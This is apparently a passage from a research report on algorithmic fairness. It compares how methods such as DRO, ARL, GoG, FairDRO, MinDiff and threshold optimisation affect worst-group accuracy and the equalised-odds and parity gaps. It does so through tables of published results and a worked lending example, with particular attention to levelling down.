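ARL raised worst-group AUC on Adult (by 0.014) and the law school records, but lowered it on COMPAS (by 0.016). Lahoti and colleagues describe the COMPAS result as no notable difference, although the fall is slightly larger than the gain on Adult. They attribute it to noisy labels and the difficulty of inferring group membership from the other features. When they gave the adversary each person's group and label instead of the ordinary features, worst-group AUC on COMPAS was 0.681, slightly higher than with ordinary training. DRO did much worse than ordinary training on COMPAS and the law school records, however they tuned it.

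Taken together, the two papers' COMPAS results are some evidence against the survey's second claim. Chai and colleagues found that both methods reduced the odds gap most on COMPAS by race, but in the other paper both methods lowered worst-group AUC on COMPAS. The odds gap may therefore have narrowed without any gain for the worst group. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two teams used different networks and data splits, and AUC doesn't determine the error rates at a threshold.

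The supplement to the ARL paper also shows that worst-group AUC can rise while the gaps between groups widen. On Adult, ordinary training gave men and women the same AUC, 0.882. Under ARL, men's rose to 0.885 and women's to 0.930. Across all eight groups, average AUCs ranged from 0.875 to 0.919 under ordinary training and from 0.881 to 0.942 under ARL. The 0.867 in the table is lower than any of these averages, presumably because it is an average of the minimum from each run. No group did worse under ARL, and the result is an improvement by a max-min standard, but the higher minimum did not bring the groups closer together.

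ARL could still affect the parity gap, because its weights depend on base rates. Lahoti and colleagues varied the share of women in the Adult training data who had high incomes. When the share was 10%, ARL gave those women much more weight than women with low incomes, and the difference shrank as the share rose. Extra weight on a group's rare positive cases should raise its selection rate. That narrows the parity gap if the group with the lower base rate also has the lower selection rate, as women do on Adult. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that another form of reweighting produced more positive predictions for groups with lower base rates and fewer for groups with higher ones.

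Two later papers tested DRO with accuracy instead of AUC, and it did no better. In *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness*, the groups are four combinations of two attributes, such as race and sex.

| | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary, DRO, ARL | Largest accuracy gap: ordinary, DRO, ARL |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.2%, 69.8%, 80.1% | 16.1, 16.9, 16.2 points |
| Law school | 74.5%, 52.3%, 74.8% | 12.1, 10.5, 11.5 points |
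| CelebA | 89.8%, 82.2%, 89.8% | 3.6, 2.4, 4.0 points |

On the law school records and CelebA, DRO narrowed the accuracy gap but greatly lowered the worst group's accuracy. *Alpha and Prejudice* compared DRO with three other methods that need only the size of the smallest group, and DRO had the lowest worst-group accuracy on all four data sets. The paper attributes this to the small groups, which made up 3% to 9% of the data. To protect a group that small, DRO has to account for very extreme reweightings of the data, which lowers accuracy for every group.

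ARL's results in the table are almost the same as those of ordinary training, partly because of how Wang and colleagues selected the models. They wanted to know how much fairness each method could achieve without losing overall performance, so they picked the point in training where its average loss was closest to that of a fully trained ordinary model. This excludes any model that gives up much overall performance to help the worst group.

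Using group labels in training makes a difference. Wang and colleagues also tested the minimax method of Martinez and colleagues, which uses these labels. Compared with ordinary training, it raised worst-group accuracy on Adult from 80.2% to 81.2% and reduced the accuracy gap from 16.1 points to 12.8. On COMPAS, worst-group accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, but the gap fell from 7.2 points to 2.2. *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities* (2025) also reports that putting more weight on the minority group in COMPAS raised worst-group accuracy and brought the groups' accuracies closer. Neither paper measured the odds gap or the parity gap.

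### Worst-group scores and equalised odds in one table

Papers that report both worst-group accuracy and the gaps between groups are hard to find. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports both, but it runs the reverse experiment, choosing thresholds to equalise the odds and then measuring worst-group accuracy. The clearest example of training for the worst group and then measuring the gaps is *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025).

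GoG builds on ARL, but its adversary also takes as input each example's gradient, which describes how that example would change the learner. For the last layer of a network, the gradient is the example's internal features multiplied by the prediction error, so two examples have similar gradients when both their features and their errors are similar. GoG links each example to the few others with the most similar gradients and calculates its weight from its neighbours as well as itself, which makes it harder for a single mislabelled example to get a large weight.

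Luo and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, on insurance claims from the bank BNP Paribas and on MIMIC-III, a set of intensive care records used to predict future diagnoses. The score in the table is AUC for the first two datasets and top-20 accuracy for MIMIC-III. Top-20 accuracy normally counts a prediction as right if the true answer is among the model's 20 most likely answers. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

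| Data and training | Worst-group score | Odds gap | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, ordinary | 41.1 | 42.1 | 64.3 |
| COMPAS, DRO | 44.2 | 31.7 | 56.1 |
| COMPAS, ARL | 44.3 | 31.9 | 56.2 |
| COMPAS, GoG | 44.9 | 29.1 | 57.2 |
| Insurance, ordinary | 48.3 | 47.7 | 73.3 |
| Insurance, DRO | 49.1 | 39.5 | 68.6 |
| Insurance, ARL | 48.9 | 39.1 | 68.8 |
| Insurance, GoG | 50.3 | 33.6 | 69.6 |
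| MIMIC-III, ordinary | 19.3 | 29.3 | 24.6 |
| MIMIC-III, DRO | 19.7 | 25.8 | 22.6 |
| MIMIC-III, ARL | 19.6 | 25.1 | 22.8 |
| MIMIC-III, GoG | 20.5 | 19.0 | 23.3 |

All three methods raised the worst-group score and narrowed the equalised-odds gap on every data set. On its face, this supports the survey's second claim.

The COMPAS and insurance results could also arise if training simply made the model's scores more random. The worst groups start with an AUC below 50%, so the ordinary model ranks their members worse than chance. More random scores would lower the overall AUC towards 50%, raise the worst group's AUC towards 50%, and shrink the odds gap towards zero. The COMPAS results in the table fit this pattern, with the overall AUC losing about half or more of its lead over chance under each method. The insurance results look similar, except that GoG lifts the worst group just past 50%.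 The methods may well have done something more useful than add noise, but these two data sets can't show that they did.

MIMIC-III is better evidence, since a model that guessed among many diagnoses would do worse for every group. DRO and ARL raised the worst group's score by only 0.4 and 0.3 points, not far above the variation between runs. GoG raised it by 1.1 points and cut the odds gap by about a third, but lowered the overall score by 1.4 points. Removing parts of GoG also worsened both measures. Without the graph, the worst group's score on MIMIC-III fell from 20.5 to 20.0 and the odds gap grew from 19.0 points to 24.3.

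Methods that don't train for the worst group can show the same association between the two measures. Luo and colleagues also tested FairRF, which weakens the link between the model's predictions and features thought to be related to the protected attribute. It did about as well as DRO and ARL on both measures for COMPAS and MIMIC-III. But the two measures don't always improve together. FairCB, which oversamples within clusters of similar people, narrowed the odds gap on the insurance data by about five points, while the worst group's AUC fell from 48.3% to 48.0%.

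The set-up also limits what a lender can learn from the table. The odds gap here is the sum of the differences between pairs of groups, not the largest one, so its size isn't comparable with the gaps elsewhere in this report. The insurance "groups" come from four anonymised columns that the authors picked with a statistical test, and nobody outside the company knows whether they describe anything like race or sex. All the methods also relied on group labels to some extent, because training stopped once the worst group's validation score had failed to improve for 20 passes through the data.

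Luo and colleagues left out statistical parity on purpose. They cite clinicians who point out that some diseases are more common in some populations, so a model that diagnosed every group at the same rate could be wrong. That is a fair reason for a hospital, but it means that the best evidence for a link between worst-group accuracy and equalised odds comes from a study that did not measure statistical parity.

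### When the worst group's scores simply shift

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) suggests one way that training for the worst group changes the odds gap. It compared ordinary training with group DRO for detecting abusive comments, using known groups of comments that mention a particular identity. Ordinary models often give harmless comments in these groups toxicity scores that are too high.

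The paper uses three versions of AUC. The first measures how often a toxic comment that doesn't mention the identity scores higher than a harmless comment that does. Group DRO improved this for all eight identities. The second measures how often a toxic comment that mentions the identity scores higher than a harmless comment that doesn't, and this got worse for every identity with enough data to measure it. The third, the ordinary AUC among comments that mention the identity, didn't change.

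The likely explanation is that group DRO lowered the scores of comments that mention an identity, relative to other comments, without getting better at telling toxic ones from harmless ones. With the same threshold for everyone, the system would then flag fewer of the harmless comments that mention an identity and miss more of the toxic ones. If it previously flagged both kinds too readily compared with other comments, the gaps in false positive rate and true positive rate would both narrow. If only the false positive rates differed, closing that gap would open one in the true positive rate.

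Group DRO also closed the gaps in calibration, but only by making the predicted probabilities less accurate for everyone. This would look like a success if only the gaps were reported. The average calibration error for comments that mention none of the identities rose from 0.010 to 0.118, and the overall error grew tenfold.

### Putting the odds gap inside the worst case

Jung, Park and colleagues (2023) changed the worst-case objective to guarantee that it narrows the odds gap, which might otherwise happen only by luck. They describe their method, FairDRO, in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*.

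They start from the difference in conditional accuracy (DCA), which is the largest difference in accuracy between groups for each true label, averaged over the labels. With two labels, DCA averages the largest differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, so it is zero exactly when equalised odds holds. The lender in the report's opening example has differences of 30 and 10 points, so its DCA is 20 points.

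FairDRO runs a separate worst-case problem for each label and averages the results:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y}\;\max_{q^y}\;\sum_g q^y_g\,L_{yg}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{yg}$ is the loss for people in group $g$ with true label $y$, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of labels. The weights $q^y_g$ add up to 1 within each label, and a number $\rho$ limits how far they can move from equal weights. Jung and colleagues prove that the inner maximum equals the groups' average loss plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation of their losses. With two groups whose error rates are $a$ and $b$, this becomes

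$$\frac{a+b}{2} + \sqrt{\rho}\;\frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

For each label, FairDRO minimises the average error plus a penalty on the gap between the groups' errors, $a$ and $b$. Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the usual worst-case objective, which is the larger of the two errors. With two groups, minimising the worst error is therefore the same as minimising the average error plus half the gap. This is the accuracy gap when the groups are whole populations, and splitting the problem by label gives the two gaps that make up the equalised odds gap.

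As an example of what happens as $\rho$ grows, the lender wrongly refuses 10% of good borrowers in group A and 40% in group B.

| $\rho$ | Weights on A and B | Objective | Objective if A's error rises to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 25% | 30% |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | −0.5, 1.5 | 55% | 50% |

With $\rho = 4$, group A's weight is negative, so the objective improves if the lender refuses more of A's good borrowers and treats B as before. Jung and colleagues deliberately allow negative weights because they let training push harder against the group with high accuracy. But harming a better-served group never improves a max-min objective. For two groups, training for the worst group therefore ends at $\rho = 1$, and above that value levelling down can improve the objective.

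Splitting by label also differs from the group DRO of Sagawa and colleagues, which uses the worst of all four cells. In the example, the worst cell is group B's good borrowers, with an error of 40%. Suppose the lender cuts the false positive rate in group A from 20% to 10%, matching group B's. The worst cell's error is still 40%, so the group DRO objective does not change. The FairDRO objective with $\rho = 1$ improves, because the worst error among defaulters falls from 20% to 10%.

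In practice the correspondence is less exact than in the algebra. Error rates change in jumps, so Jung and colleagues use them only to set the weights, and they train the model on a smooth loss. They also blend each new set of weights with the old one, because otherwise the weights oscillated as the groups' losses fluctuated.

The experiments compared FairDRO with nine fairness methods and with ordinary training with balanced cells, on Adult, COMPAS, two sets of face photographs and a large set of online comments. Across many settings of each method, FairDRO generally had the best trade-off between accuracy and DCA, although a method that learns from a teacher network reached higher accuracy on one of the photograph sets. On COMPAS, for one of the true labels, the accuracy gap between the two racial groups almost disappeared during training, on both training and test data.

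The most useful comparison is between FairDRO and a version of it that pools all the cells into one worst-case problem. The pooled version had worse trade-offs on every data set shown except Adult. This suggests that worst-case training alone doesn't account for the smaller odds gap, and that it matters which errors training compares with each other. The nine rival methods didn't include standard group DRO, so the paper doesn't show how much of the benefit a lender could get from that method.

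Jung and colleagues don't report worst-group accuracy, but when there are two groups, their curves are enough to calculate something close to it. They report balanced accuracy, the plain average over the four combinations of group and label. Subtracting half the DCA from it gives the accuracy of the worse-served group within each label, averaged over the two labels. If DCA falls by ten points and balanced accuracy by three, that average rises by two points, so the worse-served groups have gained overall. If balanced accuracy falls by more than five points for the same fall in DCA, the average falls too, and the smaller gap comes from levelling down.

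## Experiments that close the gaps and then measure the worst group

A lender can close a gap by serving the worse-off group better or by serving the other group worse, and a gap measure improves either way. In the opening example, 90% of group A's good borrowers get a loan, compared with 60% of group B's. Raising group B's rate to 90% removes the difference, but so does lowering group A's to 60%.

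The second option is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making better-served groups worse off without benefiting the worst-served group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) points out that fairness methods usually raise a rate for some groups and lower it for others. Lowering a rate counts as levelling down only if the disadvantaged group's gain didn't depend on it. If a lender has a fixed number of loans, each extra loan to group B means one fewer for group A, which is a transfer. If the lender refuses more applicants from group A without making more loans to group B, that is levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down is rarely justified, but experiments are needed to show how often it happens.

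Many experiments report only overall accuracy and a fairness gap, so they can't show whether narrowing the gap helped the worst group. Suppose two groups of equal size have accuracies of 90% and 80%, and a fairness method narrows the equalised odds gap while overall accuracy falls from 85% to 83%. The new accuracies could be 84% and 82%, which is a gain for the worse-served group, or 88% and 78%, which is a loss for both.

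Levelling down also occurs outside the laboratory. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to show ads for opportunities such as housing more evenly across groups. The system reduced the differences measured under the settlement, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads.

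### A gap penalty compared with ARL

Lahoti and colleagues, who developed ARL to help the worst-served group, compared it with MinDiff, which penalises differences between groups' scores. They used a similar network for both and gave MinDiff one penalty for sex and one for race. Across the three data sets, MinDiff's gaps in false positive rate were 2 to 5 points by sex and 1 to 19 points by race. Lahoti and colleagues report that MinDiff narrowed the gaps but don't give the gaps under ordinary training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

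| | Worst-group AUC: ordinary, MinDiff, ARL | Overall AUC: ordinary, MinDiff, ARL |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867, 0.835, 0.881 | 0.898, 0.847, 0.907 |
| Law school | 0.790, 0.805, 0.798 | 0.813, 0.826, 0.823 |
| COMPAS | 0.674, 0.645, 0.658 | 0.748, 0.730, 0.743 |

The paper compares MinDiff with ARL, but comparing it with ordinary training shows the penalty's effect more directly. MinDiff lowered the worst group's AUC by about 0.03 on Adult and COMPAS but raised it by 0.015 on the law school records, where it beat ARL by 0.007. That lead is small, since ARL's AUC for white women, one of its lowest on these records, varied by about as much from run to run. Overall AUC on the law school records also rose compared with ordinary training, so the penalty may also have reduced overfitting.

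Lahoti and colleagues see an "intrinsic mismatch" between closing gaps and helping protected groups. Results on two of three data sets support this view, though there are some doubts about how they used MinDiff. The settings they list as tuned don't include the penalty's weight, which controls the trade-off between accuracy and a smaller gap. They also cite an earlier paper for MinDiff than the one by Prost and colleagues, who found that an older penalty based on correlation reduced accuracy on Adult far more than their own version did. A different penalty or a lower weight might have done less harm.

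### Fairness methods on face photographs

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested whether fairness methods for image classifiers help the group the classifier serves worst. They trained deep networks to recognise attributes such as glasses or a smile in CelebA photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. The methods came with different networks and code, so the researchers compared each one with ordinary training in the same set-up. The table gives averages over 13 attributes. The odds gap is the sum of the differences in true and false positive rate, and the last three columns show changes in percentage points.

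| Method | Odds gap: ordinary, method | Worst-group accuracy | Best-group accuracy | Worst-group true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting examples | 18.1, 9.0 | −0.46 | −0.31 | +2.65 |
| Predicting attribute and sex together | 18.1, 18.1 | −0.13 | +0.03 | −2.03 |
| Separate outputs for each sex | 18.1, 13.3 | −0.59 | −0.62 | +8.96 |
| Hiding sex from the internal features | 18.1, 21.5 | −1.44 | −0.51 | −16.37 |
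| Adding synthetic photographs | 16.5, 12.0 | −0.29 | −0.43 | −0.09 |
| Penalty on the true positive gap | 16.5, 5.1 | −2.28 | −0.04 | −9.00 |
| Training on blended examples | 10.1, 4.3 | −5.08 | −3.43 | −28.65 |

All seven methods lowered worst-group accuracy, and all but one also lowered best-group accuracy. Some of these changes are only a few tenths of a point, and the paper gives no range for them, so the smallest may be noise. Five methods clearly narrowed the odds gap. Among the methods that narrowed it, the two that reduced it to about five points or less lowered worst-group accuracy the most.

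In the table, the penalty lowered the worst group's accuracy by 2.3 points and hardly changed the best group's, although Zietlow and colleagues describe the best-served groups as losing most. Their description does fit the true positive rate, which the penalty targets. The higher of the two sexes' rates fell from 73.9% to 56.1%, and the lower fell from 61.3% to 52.3%. So the network came closer to equality by missing more smiles and glasses in both sexes.

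Two methods look much better by true positive rate than by accuracy. Giving each sex its own output raised the lower of the two true positive rates by nine points and narrowed the equalised-odds gap by about five points, while the worst group's accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Someone who mainly wants the classifier to catch positive cases would consider that an improvement for the worst-served group. Reweighting had a similar but smaller effect.

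Zietlow and colleagues explain the losses by splitting a group's expected error into three parts. Noise $N$ comes from labels that no model could predict, bias $B$ from patterns that the model can't fit, and variance $V$ from the fact that the model learned from a limited sample. For groups $A$ and $B$, the gap in error is

$$|(N_A + B_A + V_A) - (N_B + B_B + V_B)|$$

A simple model on a table of loan records has a lot of noise and bias, and both already appear as errors on the training data. A constraint can therefore shift errors from one group to the other during training, and the shift will mostly carry over to new cases. A large image network can fit every training photograph. With one fixed label per photograph, the training error falls to nearly zero and the gap becomes roughly $|V_A - V_B|$, a difference that shows up only on new photographs. A network with no training errors already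 satisfies equalised odds on its training data, so a constraint applied there has almost nothing to correct. (Group DRO had the same difficulty on CelebA until Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly.)

A method can narrow the gap on new photographs by making the model worse, because constant and random classifiers satisfy equalised odds. Suppose the lender in the opening example replaces a random half of its decisions with coin tosses. The true positive rate falls from 90% to 70% in group A and from 60% to 55% in group B, while the false positive rate rises from 20% to 35% in group A and from 10% to 30% in group B. The odds gap halves, from 30 points to 15, and so does the parity gap. Accuracy drops from 86% to 68% in group A and from 81% to 65.5% in group B.

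Zietlow and colleagues suggest several ways a fairness method could have a similar effect, such as adding noise to training or using unsuitable synthetic images, but they don't test which of these happened. Their argument also doesn't apply to statistical parity, because a network that fits its training labels perfectly still has a training parity gap equal to the difference in base rates, which a parity penalty could reduce.

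### More varied data for the worst group

If the problem is variance, the remedy is more data, or at least more varied data, for the worst-served group. Zietlow and colleagues generate it with g-SMOTE, a method that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to turn lists of numbers into realistic images. Their GAN can also turn an image back into numbers. g-SMOTE takes a training photograph and a few similar ones with the same label, picks a random point between their lists of numbers, and generates a new face from it. The new face gets the same label, on the assumption that a face generated between several smiling faces is also smiling. During training, the adaptive version repeatedly uses a held-out set to find the worst-served group and adds new images from that group.

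They tried this with two groups, men and women, and with four groups, one for each combination of sex and true label. The averages below cover 32 attributes.

| Target and training | Overall accuracy | Worst accuracy | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, ordinary | 89.4% | 85.7% | 33.6 points |
| Two groups, adaptive g-SMOTE | 89.6% | 85.9% | 35.5 points |
| Four cells, ordinary | 87.4% | 61.7% | 30.9 points |
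| Four cells, g-SMOTE without targeting | 87.3% | 61.8% | 31.2 points |
| Four cells, adaptive g-SMOTE | 85.8% | 68.1% | 19.3 points |

(The two-group rows use 10,000 training photographs and the four-cell rows use 160,000.)

Worst-group accuracy rose slightly with two groups, but the odds gap grew. With four cells, accuracy in the worst cell rose by more than six points and the odds gap shrank by more than a third. This fits the limits derived earlier, because a minimum accuracy for every cell restricts the odds gap much more tightly than a minimum for every group. Extra images alone had almost no effect on the four cells, so the improvement came from directing them at the worst cell. Doing so lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points.

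Zietlow and colleagues recommend collecting more real examples from the worst-served group when the training set isn't fixed by a benchmark. They also recommend judging models by that group's error, because random or constant decisions don't reduce it.

### An audit of equalised odds on census data

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, by Yash Vardhan Tomar, measures how enforcing equalised odds through threshold optimisation affects the worst-served group. The models predict a person's income, employment, public health coverage or change of address from US census records. For each of these four tasks, Tomar used 28 splits, with training and test data from different years or states, and ran each split with five random seeds. The main model is logistic regression. Tomar measured gaps by race, by sex and across race-by-sex groups, leaving out any group with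 fewer than 25 people in the test data.

Averaged over all runs, threshold optimisation narrowed the race-by-sex odds gap by 8.7 points compared with ordinary training. Overall accuracy and the accuracy of the worst race-by-sex group both fell by 13.3 points. These two figures match partly by a coincidence of averaging, as the results for each task show.

| Task | Odds gap | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
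|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −4.9 points | −9.2 points | −8.5 points |
| Income | −13.6 points | −9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Change of address | −4.6 points | −22.8 points | −21.2 points |
| Public health coverage | −11.7 points | −11.6 points | −10.2 points |

These losses overstate how much equality reduces accuracy, because the two methods optimise different measures. Ordinary training predicts whichever label is more likely. The threshold method maximises balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate, so positive and negative cases count equally however rare either is. Suppose 20% of a group would repay, and the lender moves from a strict threshold (50% true positive rate, 5% false positive rate) to a looser one (80% and 20%). Balanced accuracy rises from 72.5% to 80%, but accuracy falls from 86% to 80%, even though the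 lender has imposed no fairness constraint.

Threshold optimisation lowered balanced accuracy by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points in the worst group. This is the better estimate of the harm, and it is still substantial. The method was meant to maximise balanced accuracy, yet it scored below a model that wasn't optimised for it. Some of the loss may be due to missing group labels. The averages include runs in which Tomar hid some or all of the labels from the method, to imitate incomplete records, and the losses grew as more labels were hidden.

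### What chance alone would produce

Tomar also counted how often a method that narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point harmed race-by-sex groups. A case counted as a regression if the corresponding race-by-sex gap widened by at least one point, or if the worst race-by-sex group lost at least half a point of accuracy. Threshold optimisation regressed in 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a race or sex gap by that much.

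That figure needs a baseline, because accuracy in the worst of about a dozen small groups can change by half a point by chance. In a group of 161 people, the typical size here, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about three points. Tomar therefore compared pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, which also determines which records the audit samples. Neither model is designed to be fairer, but sometimes one happens to have a smaller gap by race or sex. In those cases the same test found a regression 55.0% of the time, so only the excess over that rate is evidence against a fairness method.

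The 94.2% also includes many models that an auditor would reject. Tomar's audit recommends a model for equalised odds only if its accuracy is within one point of ordinary training's. Of the 15,147 threshold-optimisation cases, 256 (1.7%) meet this condition. Their regression rate is 61.7% (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 70.1%), which is not statistically distinguishable from the 55.0% baseline.

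This result shows that an auditor who follows this rule would seldom choose a threshold-optimised model, and that there is little evidence of extra harm when it happens. It doesn't show that the threshold method is harmless, because the filter removes the models that cause most of the harm. A model that has lost less than one point of accuracy overall is unlikely to have lost much in any large group. The filter also uses plain accuracy, so it rejects some models only because their threshold changed. When Tomar repeated the full count with balanced accuracy for the worst group, the excess was smaller but remained, with a regression rate of 74.6% against a baseline of 50.2%.

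Tomar tested whether the method harmed one group in particular by following each race-by-sex group from the ordinary model to the adjusted one. The hardest-hit group typically lost 5.6 points more balanced accuracy than the population as a whole. Two ordinary models with different seeds produced a difference of 6.2 points, so the losses were no more concentrated than chance would make them. Tomar concludes that the method levels down. However, the worst-served group changed more often than chance explains. Among the cases where the worst group lost accuracy, a different group became the worst-served 73.4% of the time, compared with 58.4% for pairs of ordinary models.

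The large accuracy losses came from threshold optimisation, and the other methods in the audit changed the results much less. Reweighing, for example, weights the training data so that group and label become unrelated. It narrowed the odds gap between races by 0.6 points and lowered accuracy in the worst race-by-sex group by about 0.1 points.

### Why a shared pair of error rates costs accuracy

Threshold optimisation uses a model's existing predictions, which limits the error rates each group can have. Hardt and colleagues draw the possible rates as a region on a graph, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. In the opening example, the model's decisions put group A at (20%, 90%). The lender can keep those decisions, refuse everyone in the group (0%, 0%), approve everyone (100%, 100%) or reverse every decision (80%, 10%). By choosing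 among these four options at random, it can reach exactly the points in the four-sided figure that has them as corners. Group B has a similar figure with one corner at (10%, 60%).

For both groups to have the same true and false positive rates, that pair of rates must lie inside both figures, and neither group's current pair does. Group A currently has a true positive rate of 90% at a false positive rate of 20%, where group B can reach at most 64%. Group B currently has a true positive rate of 60% at a false positive rate of 10%, where group A can reach at most 45%. The upper edges of the two figures cross at the rates given earlier for this lender, a false positive rate of 13.7% and a true positive rate of 61.6%. Balanced accuracy there is 74% in both groups, down from 85% in group A and 75% in group B.

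If the lender has scores, each group's figure becomes the larger region under its ROC curve. The lender may then only have to level down, lowering the easier group's rates to match the harder group's best point. If the curves cross, or if there are many groups, the shared region can lie below every group's preferred point, in which case every group does worse. Even the worst-served group did worse in the audit, which is unsurprising given that it compared up to nine racial categories, some of them small.

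The limit is less strict for a lender who can retrain. *Attainability and Optimality* proves that the best classifier trained to satisfy equalised odds is at least as good as the best one obtained by adjusting finished predictions, because training can use everything known about each applicant, while adjustment uses only the prediction and the group. The proof applies to the best possible classifiers, but the results on face photographs show that training for a smaller gap often produces much worse ones.

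### How much depends on the set-up

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied threshold optimisation in eight settings, including lending, health care and education. The results depended strongly on choices unrelated to fairness, though the study didn't measure worst-group accuracy.

One such choice is the operating point. On records from the lender Lending Club, one model predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest quarter. After the method imposed statistical parity, the ratio fell to 0.97. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from less than 4%, when only 20% defaulted. A bank that refused everyone the model flagged would turn away far more people at every income level. The difference in rates only fell from 2.4 points to 1.8, so the ratio improved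 mainly because all the rates rose. Narla's version of the method also maximises balanced accuracy, and Narla did not compare it with a model that maximised balanced accuracy without a constraint, so the rise may owe more to the new objective than to parity.

The results also depend on the base model. On law school records, the method cut the parity gap by 96% to 97% whichever model supplied the scores, but accuracy fell by 15.9 points with gradient boosting, 14.8 with logistic regression and only 1.0 with a random forest. But with a random forest on data from 395 school pupils, the parity gap rose from 23.5 points to 36.3. The forest had fitted its training records perfectly, and the method chose its thresholds on those same records, so the thresholds didn't suit new pupils. When Narla chose them on held-out records instead, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

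Zietlow and colleagues identified the same problem in image networks, and here a simple change to the procedure solved it. The problem doesn't explain the losses in Tomar's audit, which already set thresholds on held-out records. The regression rate in that audit was also nearly the same with a random forest (93.5%) as with logistic regression.

Very small groups can distort the gaps. For one of Narla's models on COMPAS, the odds gap before any adjustment was 100 points, the largest possible. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people, which together had eight members in the test data, reduced it to 29.6 points. A method that appears to close such a gap may have changed the decisions for only a few people.

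### When a smaller gap did help the worst group

Fairness methods could look worse than they are if they are poorly tuned, or better than they are if ordinary training is poorly tuned. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tuned every method, including ordinary training, separately on seven image datasets. Among versions of a method, they preferred one that improved both groups on validation data, then one that helped the worse-served group at the other's expense. They accepted a version that harmed both groups only if there was nothing better.

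Even so, GapReg, which penalises gaps during training, harmed both groups on five of the seven test sets. On the other two, it helped the worse-served group and harmed the better-served one. So tuning doesn't fully explain levelling down. But group DRO, which trains for the worst group and so never rewards levelling down, also harmed both groups on five test sets.

The same methods can have opposite effects on different data. The table compares ordinary training with three methods on two datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise wavy hair and the groups are men and women. In Waterbirds, the groups are photographs with land or water in the background. MCDP also adds a gap penalty to training. FSCL trains the network to give images with the same label similar internal features, whatever their group. For both gap scores, a higher score means a smaller gap.

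| Data and training | Worst-group accuracy | Equalised odds score | Parity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary | 83.8% | 81.9 | 67.2 |
| CelebA, GapReg | 83.2% | 93.9 | 75.9 |
| CelebA, MCDP | 77.1% | 89.6 | 93.1 |
| CelebA, FSCL | 82.6% | 85.5 | 69.7 |
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 84.2% | 66.5 | 77.7 |
| Waterbirds, GapReg | 85.7% | 87.5 | 91.4 |
| Waterbirds, MCDP | 84.8% | 73.0 | 80.7 |
| Waterbirds, FSCL | 86.3% | 90.0 | 92.5 |

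All three methods narrowed both gaps on both data sets. They all lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA and raised it on Waterbirds.

This is probably because the gaps have different causes. An ordinary network trained on Waterbirds learns to use the background to identify the bird. The background doesn't predict the bird in the test data, where each kind appears equally often on land and water. Reducing the network's reliance on it therefore both corrects mistakes and narrows the gaps, and because base rates are equal, even parity doesn't conflict with accuracy. In CelebA, wavy hair is much more common among the women than among the men, so making predictions more equal between them can make the predictions less accurate.

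Tan and colleagues warn that data sets like Waterbirds may make fairness problems look easier than they are, but some experiments use data about people. On photographs of skin conditions grouped by skin tone, MCDP and FSCL both narrowed the two gaps. The worst group's AUC rose from 88.4% to 90.5% with MCDP and to 89.8% with FSCL.

RandAugment was the most reliable way to help the worst-served group in this benchmark, although it isn't a fairness method. It distorts training images at random to make them more varied, and it improved results for both groups on all seven test sets. But it didn't always narrow the gaps between them. On Waterbirds, the equalised odds score rose from 66.5 to 69.0, but the parity score fell from 77.7 to 77.3.

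## Comparisons of many models, and how the metric picks the winner

Most of the experiments above compare a few methods on a few data sets. Larger studies train hundreds or thousands of models under the same conditions, so they can test whether the models with the highest worst-group accuracy also have small gaps between groups.

A metric can influence a comparison of models at three points: the objective that training minimises, the rule for choosing settings or a stopping point, and the score that ranks the finished models. Researchers might train a model to narrow the equalised odds gap, choose its settings by worst-group AUC and then rank it by overall accuracy. Its rank would depend on all three choices.

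### Seventeen kinds of model on tabular data

Gardner and colleagues trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model on eight tabular data sets. A configuration is one choice of settings, such as the number of trees or the size of a penalty. Seven kinds used ordinary training: logistic regression, support vector machines, neural networks and four types of tree ensemble, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Another seven were neural networks with robust objectives, including group DRO and label-free DRO. The other three combined gradient boosting, a tree ensemble, with a method for closing gaps between groups, such as the reductions approach or threshold optimisation.

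The table gives the highest worst-group accuracy that any configuration reached, in per cent, for six of the 17. LightGBM is a fast version of gradient boosting.

| Data | Neural network, ordinary | Neural network, group DRO | Boosting, ordinary | Boosting, reductions | Boosting, thresholds | LightGBM, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 79.1 | 78.3 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 79.8 |
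| Public health coverage | 73.8 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 72.3 | 74.5 |
| Adult | 81.4 | 80.7 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 80.9 | 83.7 |
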